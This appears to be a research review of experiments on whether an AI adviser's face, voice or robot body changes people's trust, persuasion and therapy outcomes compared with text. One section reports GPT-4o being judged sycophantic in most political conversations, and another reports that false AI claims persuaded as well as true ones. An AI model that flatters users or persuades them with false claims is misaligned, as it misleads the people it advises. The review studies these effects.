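A visible face might still make people more forgiving. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) tested whether people trust an unreliable virtual agent more if it is attractive. Nineteen people answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each. In each set, an agent offered suggestions for six questions. A reliable agent was right on five, and an unreliable one on three.

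Each person met four agents. Two had a very attractive face and voice, and two had an average face and voice. One agent in each pair was reliable and the other was unreliable. People could look up answers in a search engine. They gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | Effect of attractiveness | Effect of reliability |
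|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | Higher | No significant difference |
| Rated accuracy | Higher | No significant difference |
| Right suggestions accepted | No significant difference (p = 0.064) | More |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | No significant difference (p = 0.867) | Fewer |

People rated the attractive agent that was correct half the time as more accurate than the average-looking agent that was correct five times out of six. They had seen whether each answer was correct, so a careful count would have corrected this impression. But they did not appear to accept more wrong suggestions from attractive agents.

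One likely reason is that people could check the suggestions and lost points for wrong answers. They spent less time on questions when an attractive agent offered a suggestion (p = 0.022), so they may have checked a little less. The test of wrong suggestions was also imprecise, because each set contained only one or three. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the test could have missed a difference of about half a standard deviation.

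Yuksel and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. In a preliminary study, people thought the attractive voices sounded more human, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected participants' preferences. Every agent also had a face, so the experiment compared more attractive agents with less attractive ones, not agents with and without a face.

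### Humanlike agents that people followed less

Other experiments suggest that making an adviser more humanlike can reduce its influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarises four by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they considered the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, people made moral judgements, such as what to do if a restaurant undercharged them. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more.

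The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. People who played with the humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played with the robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent when it failed to cooperate. In the last experiment, which simulated a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either agent.

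Scott-Sharoni (2025), in *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*, compared voice agents at two extremes of humanlikeness and social intelligence. The agents did not differ in whether they had a body, so the results are about how an adviser sounds and behaves. A robot with a plain, mechanical voice might count as the less humanlike adviser even though it has a body.

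The explanation in the Georgia Tech summary is automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. This explanation fits the trivia and moral-judgement results, and would mean that social cues weaken one of a machine's advantages as an adviser. The game results fit the "computers are social actors" theory better, because people seem to have punished the humanlike agent as they would a disloyal partner.

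Georgia Tech recommends robotic agents when compliance matters for safety, which makes sense only if the agent is reliable. The summary includes how far people followed each agent's advice but not whether that advice was right, so people may have been wise to resist the humanlike agent.

### Mistakes by a lively robot and a still one

Many designers believe that an expressive robot earns enough trust to protect its reputation when it makes mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 men using the robot Pepper. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the rest met one that stayed motionless. A hidden operator followed the same script for both, although the expressive version also said things like "uh-huh" while it listened.

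Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes sessions of about two and a half hours, in which each man had three rounds with the robot, Pepper. In each round, he chatted with Pepper for four minutes, then chose one of three items for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the paintings, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his decisions to match its suggestions.

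The robot Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices. Its influence then fell by more than half, and people trusted both versions of the robot less, including the one with an expressive body.

It is less certain that expressiveness made the loss worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Four of the researchers are more cautious in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). They write that mistakes reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

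The evidence for that change comes from forehead sensors and saliva samples. When the lively robot made mistakes, two brain regions involved in noticing broken norms and judging other people's intentions became more active and more closely coordinated. Men who showed this response had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. Men with more oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less followed less of its advice.

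The researchers found this whole chain only with the lively robot. They infer that people took its mistakes as social offences and the still robot's as technical faults, but they describe the analysis as exploratory. With about 25 men in each group, a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weaker version of the chain in the still robot's group.

The mistakes also came last in every session, when the men may have been tired of Pepper's arguments. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses, including some with a counterbalanced order, gave small but consistent support for the link with oxytocin. The still robot also had a body, so this experiment, like the survival task with the moving telepresence robot, tests gesture and expression rather than physical presence.

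The timing of the mistakes may explain why Pepper lost influence while the guide robot's earlier mistakes made no visible difference in the fire alarm experiment. Pepper gave poor reasons while it was trying to persuade people, whereas the guide robot had taken a wrong turn on an unrelated trip. Robinette and colleagues also found that people questioned their robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In both experiments, people seem to have given more weight to the robot's current advice than to its past behavior.

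### How to separate the body from the advice

Herse and colleagues came closer to testing whether a body increases overreliance. They had advisers give poor restaurant advice, and having a body made no difference to how much people trusted the advisers.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to receive the same advice as text, as a voice, from an animated character with that voice, or from a robot in the room with that voice. Every group would receive both right and wrong advice, with equally good arguments for each, because people can spot a mistake when the argument for it is illogical. Language models make it easier to match the arguments, since Jones and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for an assistant that argued for the truth. The researchers could write the arguments with a model beforehand and record them, so that the wording would be the same in every group.

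People would answer each question before and after the advice. The main result would be how well they separate good advice from bad:

discernment = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted.

If a robot raises the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept by ten percentage points each, people follow it more but are no less discerning. Their discernment falls by ten points if only the share of wrong advice accepted rises by that amount. In the hypothetical quiz with 20 questions, discernment was 40 points with text and 13 with the robot.

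To test whether a body makes people accept more wrong advice, a study needs questions on which many people reject that advice when it comes from a text assistant. If 23 of 24 people already accept a wrong answer from text, a robot cannot mislead noticeably more of them. A pilot study with text alone could identify questions on which people accept about 40% of wrong advice.

Asking each person more questions would also greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If the robot raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, an experiment with one piece of wrong advice per person would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten pieces per person, it would need about 95 in each group, assuming people's underlying tendency to accept wrong advice varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

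Half of each group should learn the correct answers as they go. If a body makes people more forgiving, the robot should keep more of its influence than the text does after people learn of the mistakes. If a body makes people less critical from the beginning, the robot should have more influence than the text even among those who never find out.

The fire alarm scenario would need its own version of the test, because people in a hurry may behave differently from people taking a quiz. A lit arrow, a loudspeaker or a robot could first send people to the wrong room on their way in, then direct them from the same spot in the hallway when the alarm sounds. All three would have to direct people to the dark room rather than a working exit, since only the dark room is clearly wrong.

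## Voice, pictures and text in product advice and political conversation

Many experiments compare an adviser that has both a body and a voice with plain text, so their results combine two effects:

talking body − text = (voice − text) + (talking body − voice).

In the experiment with the speech recogniser, for example, a talking character raised trust 0.53 points above written comments, and the voice accounted for 0.23 of those points. The study was too small to separate the effect of the voice reliably from that of the visible character, but larger experiments give better estimates of the effect of voice alone.

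### A recipe with five brands in it

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive*, had 450 Dutch adults ask a virtual assistant with no face for a dinner recipe. Each person chose one of three pasta dishes, and the assistant listed eleven ingredients, five of them by brand. The researchers randomly assigned people to type to a text assistant, speak to a voice assistant, or speak to the same voice assistant while a transcript appeared on the screen.

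The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before they collected the data. They predicted that the voice would seem more humanlike than text and would take more mental effort to use. They also wanted to know whether either effect would stop people from noticing that the assistant was advertising. People might not suspect a sales pitch from an assistant they see as a friendly helper, or they might be concentrating too hard on listening to notice one.

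| Average | Text | Voice | Voice and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed humanlike (1–7) | 4.20 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Thought it aimed to sell or persuade (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Brands recognised afterwards (0–5) | 2.36 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Attitude to the brands (1–7) | 5.00 | 4.84 | 5.05 |
| Intention to buy them (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.30 |

Contrary to the first prediction, people found the text assistant significantly more humanlike than either voice assistant. Ischen and colleagues suggest that readers fill in the missing details of a text partner, while a synthetic voice keeps reminding listeners that they are talking to a machine. They used a standard Chrome browser voice in 2020, so a more natural voice might produce a different result. An earlier experiment they cite found that voice seemed more humanlike than text.

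The voice did not make the advertising more effective. A rough 95% confidence interval for intention to buy, calculated from the published averages, runs from 0.2 standard deviations in favour of text to 0.2 in favour of voice. For attitudes to the brands, it runs from 0.3 in favour of text to 0.1 in favour of voice. Both intervals exclude an advantage for voice as large as the one Yee and colleagues found for adding a face, which was a third of a standard deviation.

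Ischen and colleagues also conclude that the text assistant improved attitudes and intentions by seeming more humanlike, a gain they estimate at about 0.3 points on each scale. But people's intentions to buy were practically the same with text and with voice, so if the gain is real, some disadvantage of text must have cancelled it. A simpler explanation is that people who enjoyed the conversation rated both the assistant and the brands highly.

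### Remembering what the voice recommended

Voice had a clearer effect on memory. People who only heard the recipe recognised fewer of its brands than those who read it, and adding a transcript to the voice raised the average by about one brand. The transcript group already knew more of the brands, but the difference was still 0.8 brands after the researchers adjusted for this and several other measures. Hardly anyone could name the brands without a list to choose from, whichever assistant they had used.

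In Corston and Colman's study, by contrast, people remembered a health warning as well from an audio recording as from print. A list of eleven ingredients is probably harder to follow by ear than a warning, because the order of the items doesn't help a listener who misses one. In an experiment comparing a talking robot with text, people may therefore remember less from the robot because they can't reread what it said, and the researchers could mistakenly attribute this to its body.

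The results for mental effort are less certain. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), but no two differed significantly in direct comparisons. Effort was fairly low in every group. The transcript did not reduce it, so Ischen and colleagues suspect that the effort came from speaking to the assistant rather than listening to it.

The researchers had expected mental effort to make people less likely to notice the sales pitch, but people who reported more effort were more likely to notice it. They conclude that voice makes advertising easier to recognise. The evidence is weak. Voice raised effort by about 0.4 points, and each point of effort was associated with a 0.12-point rise in recognition, so the implied increase in recognition is only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. On average, people who used voice alone recognised the sales pitch slightly less than those who used text,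 although the difference wasn't significant.

The voice groups also lost more participants: 203 people remained with text, 113 with voice alone and 134 with voice and a transcript. Some people gave up or had technical trouble, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the recommendation. Those who remained in the voice groups were probably more patient or attentive than average, which would make voice look better than it was. A company would also have to count the customers who abandoned the voice assistant before getting a recommendation.

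Ischen concludes in her doctoral thesis, *Persuasive agents* (2022), that text and voice assistants have similar effects on what people think of a brand and whether they would buy it. She concludes the same when comparing conversational assistants with ordinary interactive websites. A talking adviser may therefore have little advantage even over a web page where customers click through a few questions.

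### A polar bear before the appeal

An animated adviser adds a picture as well as a voice. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) tested whether an emotional picture makes a text conversation more persuasive. Their pictures showed polar bears, not the adviser, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a face, but it does test the common assumption that pictures strengthen an appeal.

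The 344 participants chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to raise money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic with half of them and pessimistic with the other half. Before the chat, some people saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear and two cubs in peaceful surroundings, some saw a distressing version, and the rest saw no picture. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the six combinations of tone and picture. After the chat, everyone received an imaginary €10 and decided how much of it to give.

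People trusted the optimistic agent more than the pessimistic one, felt closer to it and considered it more competent. They gave the optimistic agent €5.42 on average and the pessimistic one €4.82, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from €0.17 less to €1.37 more for the optimistic agent, so its tone could still have had a worthwhile effect.

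The pictures had no significant effect on trust, and they seem to have reduced donations. People who saw no picture gave significantly more than those who saw the distressing one (p = 0.01). Donations after the peaceful picture fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. With the two picture groups combined, people who saw a picture gave about €0.97 less than those who did not, and they reported less empathy with the cause.

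Genç and colleagues suggest that people felt manipulated, or were tired of seeing polar bears in environmental campaigns. People may also imagine something more moving than the picture they are shown. The experiment used only one picture of each kind, so the result may be specific to those two images. The effect also disappeared in a second task, when people divided another €10 between the wildlife charity and their favourite charity.

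### Spoken arguments with language models

The recipe assistant followed a script and named some brands, whereas a language model can answer objections. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after.

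The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that defended one side, a model that defended the other, or a model with no assigned position, or to a control group that recorded their own views without talking to an AI. They told the model, GPT-4o, which position to hold but did not tell it to persuade anyone. Another language model then coded the transcripts for how GPT-4o argued.

| | "Not far enough" | No position | "Too far" |
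|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion compared with the control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which it introduced new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the person's own reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| Conversations that the coding model judged sycophantic | 87% | 98% | 87% |

All three changes were significant, so a spoken conversation with an AI can shift political opinions. But everyone who talked with the AI heard its replies rather than reading them, so the experiment can't show whether the voice made its arguments more or less persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues note that evidence comparing voice and text agents is sparse.

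Their results suggest that the content of the replies mattered. The AI used the same speech system in every group, but it moved opinions more than twice as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough than when it argued the other side. It also offered evidence more often, answered people's reasons more directly, and hedged and changed the subject less. However, the arguments for one position may be more widely accepted, and people may be more willing to tell researchers they had moved in a direction they think society approves of.

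The coding model labelled a conversation sycophantic if GPT-4o flattered the person or softened its disagreement until it no longer challenged them. People who had such conversations felt better about them and found the AI more persuasive, but their opinions did not change significantly more than other people's. This matches the earlier experiments in which people liked an adviser more when it had a body but did not follow its advice more. Few conversations lacked sycophancy, however, so the test is not very precise. Its confidence interval extends to about half a point in either direction, which is more than the effect of the AI that argued "too far".

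### A small group that used audio

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue, in both text and speech, against people's views on topics such as whether social media makes people stupid. People rated their belief in the claim being discussed from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the AI's messages and at the end.

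The audio group had 24 people. A text group of 32 discussed the same kind of claim over the same number of turns, and another text group of 106 discussed decisions from their own lives. All three groups moved significantly further towards the AI's position than a control group that talked about an unrelated subject (p = 0.002 for audio). The published totals imply that the control group had only nine members.

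Text and audio both worked, but the researchers compared each with the control group, not with each other. In their main description of the groups, they do not mention assigning people at random to text or audio, so differences between the people could affect any comparison. With groups of 24 and 32, the effects of text and audio would also have to differ by more than half a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

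People in the audio group also saw a transcript. In the recipe experiment, a transcript made a large difference to what people remembered, so this group's results may come as much from reading as from listening.

### Text that out-persuaded experts

The strongest evidence on how persuasive text alone can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

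The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models, which had no voice, face or body, moved people 4.6 points further than the human persuaders did.

In the last experiment, text also changed how much of a real £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity, but they are used to speaking to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

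Part of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI in another group to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with an AI coaching tool (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

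The limited AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. People felt they learned less from it and that its arguments were weaker, but they found it more humanlike. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This correlation doesn't establish that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. Limiting the AI also changed the length and pace of its messages.

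False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were bad at noticing which persuaders had made things up. Students had also accepted wrong quiz answers from GPT-4.5.

### Why speech might persuade less

If persuasion depends on how much information people receive, a voice has a disadvantage. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. The ten-minute spoken conversations about feminism contained about 1,310 words, including what the participants said. Listeners also can't skip to the part that interests them.

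A voice could make each argument slightly more convincing and still persuade less overall, because it leaves time for fewer arguments. This could matter a great deal for an adviser that has to answer a series of objections, but it would not affect one that recommends a single restaurant or meal.

Speech would probably help human persuaders more than it helps an AI. The debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, and most people talk several times faster. If both sides had to speak, the AI would lose much of its speed advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be more or less persuasive in audio, on video or face to face, so their results apply only to text.

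### Political messages on video and in print

A video adds a human voice, a face and moving pictures to a message, without the problems of synthetic speech. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested the common assumption that video makes political messages more compelling. People found videos more believable than text, but video changed their attitudes and what they intended to do only slightly more than text did.

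This limits how much voice and appearance are likely to add to a recorded political message. It is weaker evidence about an AI adviser, because a recording can't answer questions, notice hesitation or wait for a reply. Many political videos are also made to keep people from scrolling past, and an experiment that asks everyone to watch or read to the end removes that advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment, on live video conversations, in which listening attentively and without judgment did not make people more persuasive. Good listening, like the small talk in the exercise counselling, may improve a conversation without changing anyone's mind.

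### How much of the persuasion comes from words

To work out what share of an adviser's influence comes from its words, researchers need to measure how far people move with the text alone and with the complete adviser:

share carried by words = change with text ÷ change with the same words, voice and body.

If a text adviser moved people by 10 points and a talking character using the same words moved them by 11, text would achieve 10/11, or 91%, of the character's effect. The recipe experiment and the political videos both suggest a high share, as does the survival task in augmented reality, where adding a body to the assistant's voice made no detectable difference.

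The experiments with GPT-4o's voice and with text-only AI can't provide this figure because each measured only one of the two quantities. Dividing one result by the other wouldn't help, since the experiments used different topics, scales and models. A large effect from text shows that words alone can persuade people, but a voice might still have increased the effect.

The share can also differ between kinds of advice. It may be low for an adviser like the rabbit robot, which gave no reasons for its colour names. When an adviser makes 37 factual claims, its appearance has much less to add.

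In a live conversation, people may say more when they speak than when they type, which would lead a language model to respond to different objections. Researchers could separate the effect of these changes in wording from the effect of the voice itself with two experiments. In one, people would read or hear the same prepared arguments, which would isolate the effect of the voice. In the other, they would have ten minutes with a text or voice model that could reply freely, to show which form persuades more in practice.

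Both experiments would have to be large. If voice changes persuasion by only a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is several times the size of the recipe experiment, but well within the scale at which Hackenburg and colleagues tested text.

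## The same support or advice from a chatbot, a voice and a body

A language model produces text, which a program can display on a screen, read aloud, or pass to an animated character or a robot. Researchers can therefore compare a chatbot with a robot that uses the same model and follows the same instructions. In older experiments, they could match the quality of the advice only by using a script or having a hidden operator choose from prepared lines. With a shared model, participants can ask whatever they like and still get advice of similar quality, whichever form the adviser takes.

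Recent studies of emotional support have used both shared models and scripts to match what a chatbot and a robot say. The match is not exact, because people may tell a robot different things than they would type to a chatbot.

### A voice or a virtual human for peer support

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two language-model agents meant to support young people under stress. One was a general-purpose chatbot. The other, EmoCBT, estimated the person's distress and used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts.

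Ten people with training in psychology or peer support played the part of a distressed first-year student. Each person talked with both agents twice, once when the agent was only a voice and once when it appeared as a virtual human. Each conversation lasted five to seven minutes. The table gives the average ratings for the two agents combined, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Voice only | Virtual human |
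|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.20 |

The voice alone scored higher on all three ratings, but Wen and colleagues did not report testing the differences for significance. The difference in trust is only about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in how well the agents addressed people's concerns is about 0.6 standard deviations, and whether it is significant depends on how consistently the ten people preferred the voice, which can't be worked out from the published averages.

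The two versions of the general-purpose agent probably also had different voices. The voice-only version ran in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, while the virtual human came from another company, Soul Machines. Separate results for EmoCBT would have helped show whether the advantage of voice alone depended on this difference.

In interviews, some participants liked the virtual human's friendly face, others found it distracting, and one was distressed by its negative expressions. Another said a voice alone let them imagine someone they trusted. Ischen and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why people found a text assistant more humanlike than a talking one. *If I Can See You* also found that users of AI companions saw a conflict between giving a companion a definite body and leaving it to the imagination.

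The participants were acting, so their ratings reflect their professional opinion of the support and don't show whether it helped them. A student in real distress might care more about a friendly face, or be more disturbed by a wrong expression.

### A crossword with help from two versions of GPT-4o

The pilot study of *Botson*, the small robot that people found less helpful than a voice alone, had only six participants. They worked on a five-by-five crossword with help from the robot and from the voice version of ChatGPT, both running GPT-4o. Three started with the robot and three with ChatGPT.

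ChatGPT scored 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness and the robot scored 2.83, but the researchers did not report a significance test for the difference, and six people are too few to establish much. In a test that counts only which assistant each person rated higher, the difference would be significant only if all six had rated ChatGPT higher.

On average, people trusted neither assistant more than the other, but this result comes from a single question about which one they trusted more to give correct or useful answers. The average response was 3.00, the middle of the scale. Everyone may have been neutral, or opposite preferences may have cancelled out. Both assistants' answers also came from the same model, so people had little reason to trust one more.

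The robot had several disadvantages unrelated to its body. The researchers chose a robotic voice for it. People had to press a button to start talking to the robot, and it waited for a second of silence before processing what they had said. The researchers also told the model to keep the robot's replies to about 30 words.

Participants also found the conversation with ChatGPT smoother, even though it sometimes interrupted them. They generally liked the robot's gestures, and half found the robot more fun to use. The body may therefore have helped slightly, while the robot's voice and pauses did more harm. Playing the same voice through an ordinary loudspeaker, with the same button and word limit, would show how much of the difference came from the body.

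### Six sessions with identical content

*Advanced robot interfaces are unnecessary for effective psychological health interventions* (2026) reports a trial that used a script to keep the content the same across a text chatbot, an audio bot and a video telepresence robot. The researchers randomly assigned 49 young adults with depressive symptoms to one of the three, and each person did six sessions over two weeks. Another 18 people received no sessions. *Exploring the Impact of Robot-Delivered Interpretation Bias Modification on Depressed Young Adults* (Huang, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what is evidently the same trial, since the sample and results match.

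The exercises train people to interpret ambiguous events less negatively. In one exercise, a neighbour doesn't answer a greeting in a busy street. People fill in a missing word to conclude that the neighbour did not hear them, then answer a question about whether the neighbour was ignoring them on purpose.

Everyone typed their answers in WhatsApp. The text group read the instructions, the audio group heard them on a call, and the video group heard the same recordings while watching a small Nao robot. Comparing the audio and video groups isolates the effect of seeing the robot. But the robot appeared only in prerecorded clips that a researcher played at the right moments, so the trial didn't test the effect of having a robot in the room.

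The table gives the average scores on a standard depression questionnaire, where higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

| | Text | Audio | Video of a robot | No sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Before | 32.5 | 29.5 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| After | 17.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 24.2 |
| Improvement | 15.5 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 3.7 |

Depression scores roughly halved in the text, audio and video groups, and negative interpretations fell by about 40%. The improvements did not differ significantly between the three groups. Some of the benefit may have come from people's expectations, because the comparison group received no substitute treatment.

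### Why similar results do not prove equality

The trial was too small to show that the three forms work equally well. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between text and video, calculated from Huang's statistics, runs from about 6 points in favour of text to 6 points in favour of the robot. Six points is about half the advantage the sessions had over no sessions, so a difference that matters to patients could exist.

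With about 16 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, or roughly ten points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Huang acknowledges that the trial could have missed real effects.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two forms work about equally well. They choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as three points, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction. With a three-point limit, a trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the two forms were truly equal.

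The published article relies instead on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. Its value for the form of delivery was below 0.026, so the data were at least 38 times more probable if the form made no difference than if it did. This can happen despite the wide confidence interval because a Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers assume the form would have if it mattered. If they assume that effects are usually large, the Bayes factor can favor no effect even when there is a small one.

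The article also reports that negative interpretations fell by over three standard deviations more in people who had a better experience of the sessions, whichever form they used. However, the figures of this size in Huang's thesis are differences divided by their standard errors, which makes them look much larger. Recalculated, the differences are slightly over one standard deviation. That is still large, but people who were already improving may have enjoyed the sessions more. Experience of the sessions was not significantly linked to depression scores.

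### Therapy exercises with a robot, a chatbot or worksheets

In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) had 38 university students practise questioning negative thoughts and coping with problems for 15 days. Fourteen talked freely at home with a small robot in a crocheted cover, 12 did so with a text chatbot, and 12 filled in online worksheets. The robot and chatbot both used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

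The robot read the model's replies aloud before they appeared on the screen, and moved its head while it talked. Students typed their messages. They had to complete an exercise on each of the first eight days, but the remaining seven were optional.

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in distress score over the study | 8.8 | 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Required days with a significant fall in anxiety (of 8) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
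| Average number of optional days used (of 7) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Distress fell significantly with the robot (p = 0.042) and the worksheets (p = 0.002) but not with the chatbot. As in the colour experiment, this doesn't show that the robot worked better than the chatbot. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 8 points in favour of the chatbot to 22 in favour of the robot. The chatbot group also started with a lower average distress score (53.5 against 67.4), which left less room for improvement.

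People who used the worksheets improved the most, without any conversation. This may be partly chance, because their advantage over the robot is also not significant. Still, comparing a robot only with a chatbot could miss a cheaper alternative that works as well as either.

The results for anxiety favour the robot less than the number of days with significant results suggests. Before the first session, the robot group was much more anxious than the chatbot group (66.4 against 46.8), and several students said they were nervous about using the robot. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have raised anxiety before a session, which the exercise then reduced. When they adjusted for anxiety before each session, the robot and the chatbot did about equally well, with anxiety afterwards 6.3 points lower for the robot than for worksheets and 6.7 points lower for the chatbot.

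Students said that seeing the robot on their desk reminded them to do the exercises. The chatbot group still completed more optional sessions on average, but adherence did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.1). People may stop using an adviser when they are busy, even if they like it or feel some obligation to it.

Conversations averaged 12.0 turns and 225 words with the robot and 11.3 turns and 169 words with the chatbot, and neither difference was significant. But in interviews, students who had used the robot were much less critical of the model's mistakes. This could help people persist with a useful exercise, but it could also make them less alert to bad advice.

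The robot added a voice as well as a body, as Kian and colleagues point out. Having a laptop read the replies aloud would have separated the effects of voice and body. It would also have cost much less than the robot, which needed about $450 in parts for each student.

### Delays and voice quality

A chatbot can display a reply as soon as the model has written it. If people speak to a robot, it has to detect that they have finished and transcribe what they said before the model can respond. The robot then has to convert the reply to speech and coordinate its movements with the speech. It can therefore seem slow or inattentive even when its advice is as good as the chatbot's.

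In *Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2025), 80 people in the UK answered a survey with either a realistic talking avatar or a text chatbot. People gave more informative and detailed answers to the avatar but were not significantly more satisfied with it. Judging by their comments, this was partly because of delays between turns and partly because some people found the avatar unsettling. The more detailed answers may have little to do with the avatar's face, since people spoke to the avatar but typed to the chatbot.

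Delay also frustrated some users of the robot that recommended recipes. Researchers could measure the effect of delay by adding the same pause to a text chatbot. If people then rated the chatbot as low as the robot, the delay would be a better explanation than the body. A body might also make a pause easier to tolerate. For example, the robot in the therapy study moved its head as if breathing while it waited for students to type, which let them know it was still on.

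A better voice would probably raise a robot's ratings, but it might not make the advice more persuasive, just as the recorded voice didn't for the on-screen health counsellor. Researchers testing a more natural-sounding Botson should therefore count how many of its crossword suggestions people accept, as well as asking them how helpful it was.

### From the first session to the last

One study found that a robot's advantage grew with repeated use, although it should shrink as the novelty wears off. For *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), assistants coded transcripts from 26 students, apparently the robot and chatbot users from the therapy study, and recorded how many of each student's messages revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions and how many showed active engagement with the exercise.

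| Average share of messages | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, with the robot | 27% | 42% |
| Personal, with the chatbot | 20% | 12% |
| Actively engaged, with the robot | 84% | 90% |
| Actively engaged, with the chatbot | 79% | 69% |

The changes in personal messages (p = 0.01) and engagement (p = 0.03) both differed significantly between the robot and the chatbot. Students may have opened up as their nervousness about the robot wore off. This could matter for advice, because a model can give more relevant suggestions when it knows more about someone's problem. But the chatbot users also did more optional sessions, and some students said they had run out of things to discuss, so less personal messages don't necessarily mean they had lost interest.

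Ratings in Huang's trial may have followed a different pattern. Those of the video robot started higher and then declined, while those of the text chatbot rose and those of the audio bot stayed fairly steady, but none of these trends was clear enough to rule out chance. The robot in that trial played fixed clips and responded only to the answers in an exercise, whereas the students' robot could discuss whatever had happened that day. A body may therefore hold people's interest for longer when the conversation changes from one session to the next. Researchers could test this by giving the same robot a script for some people and a language model for others.
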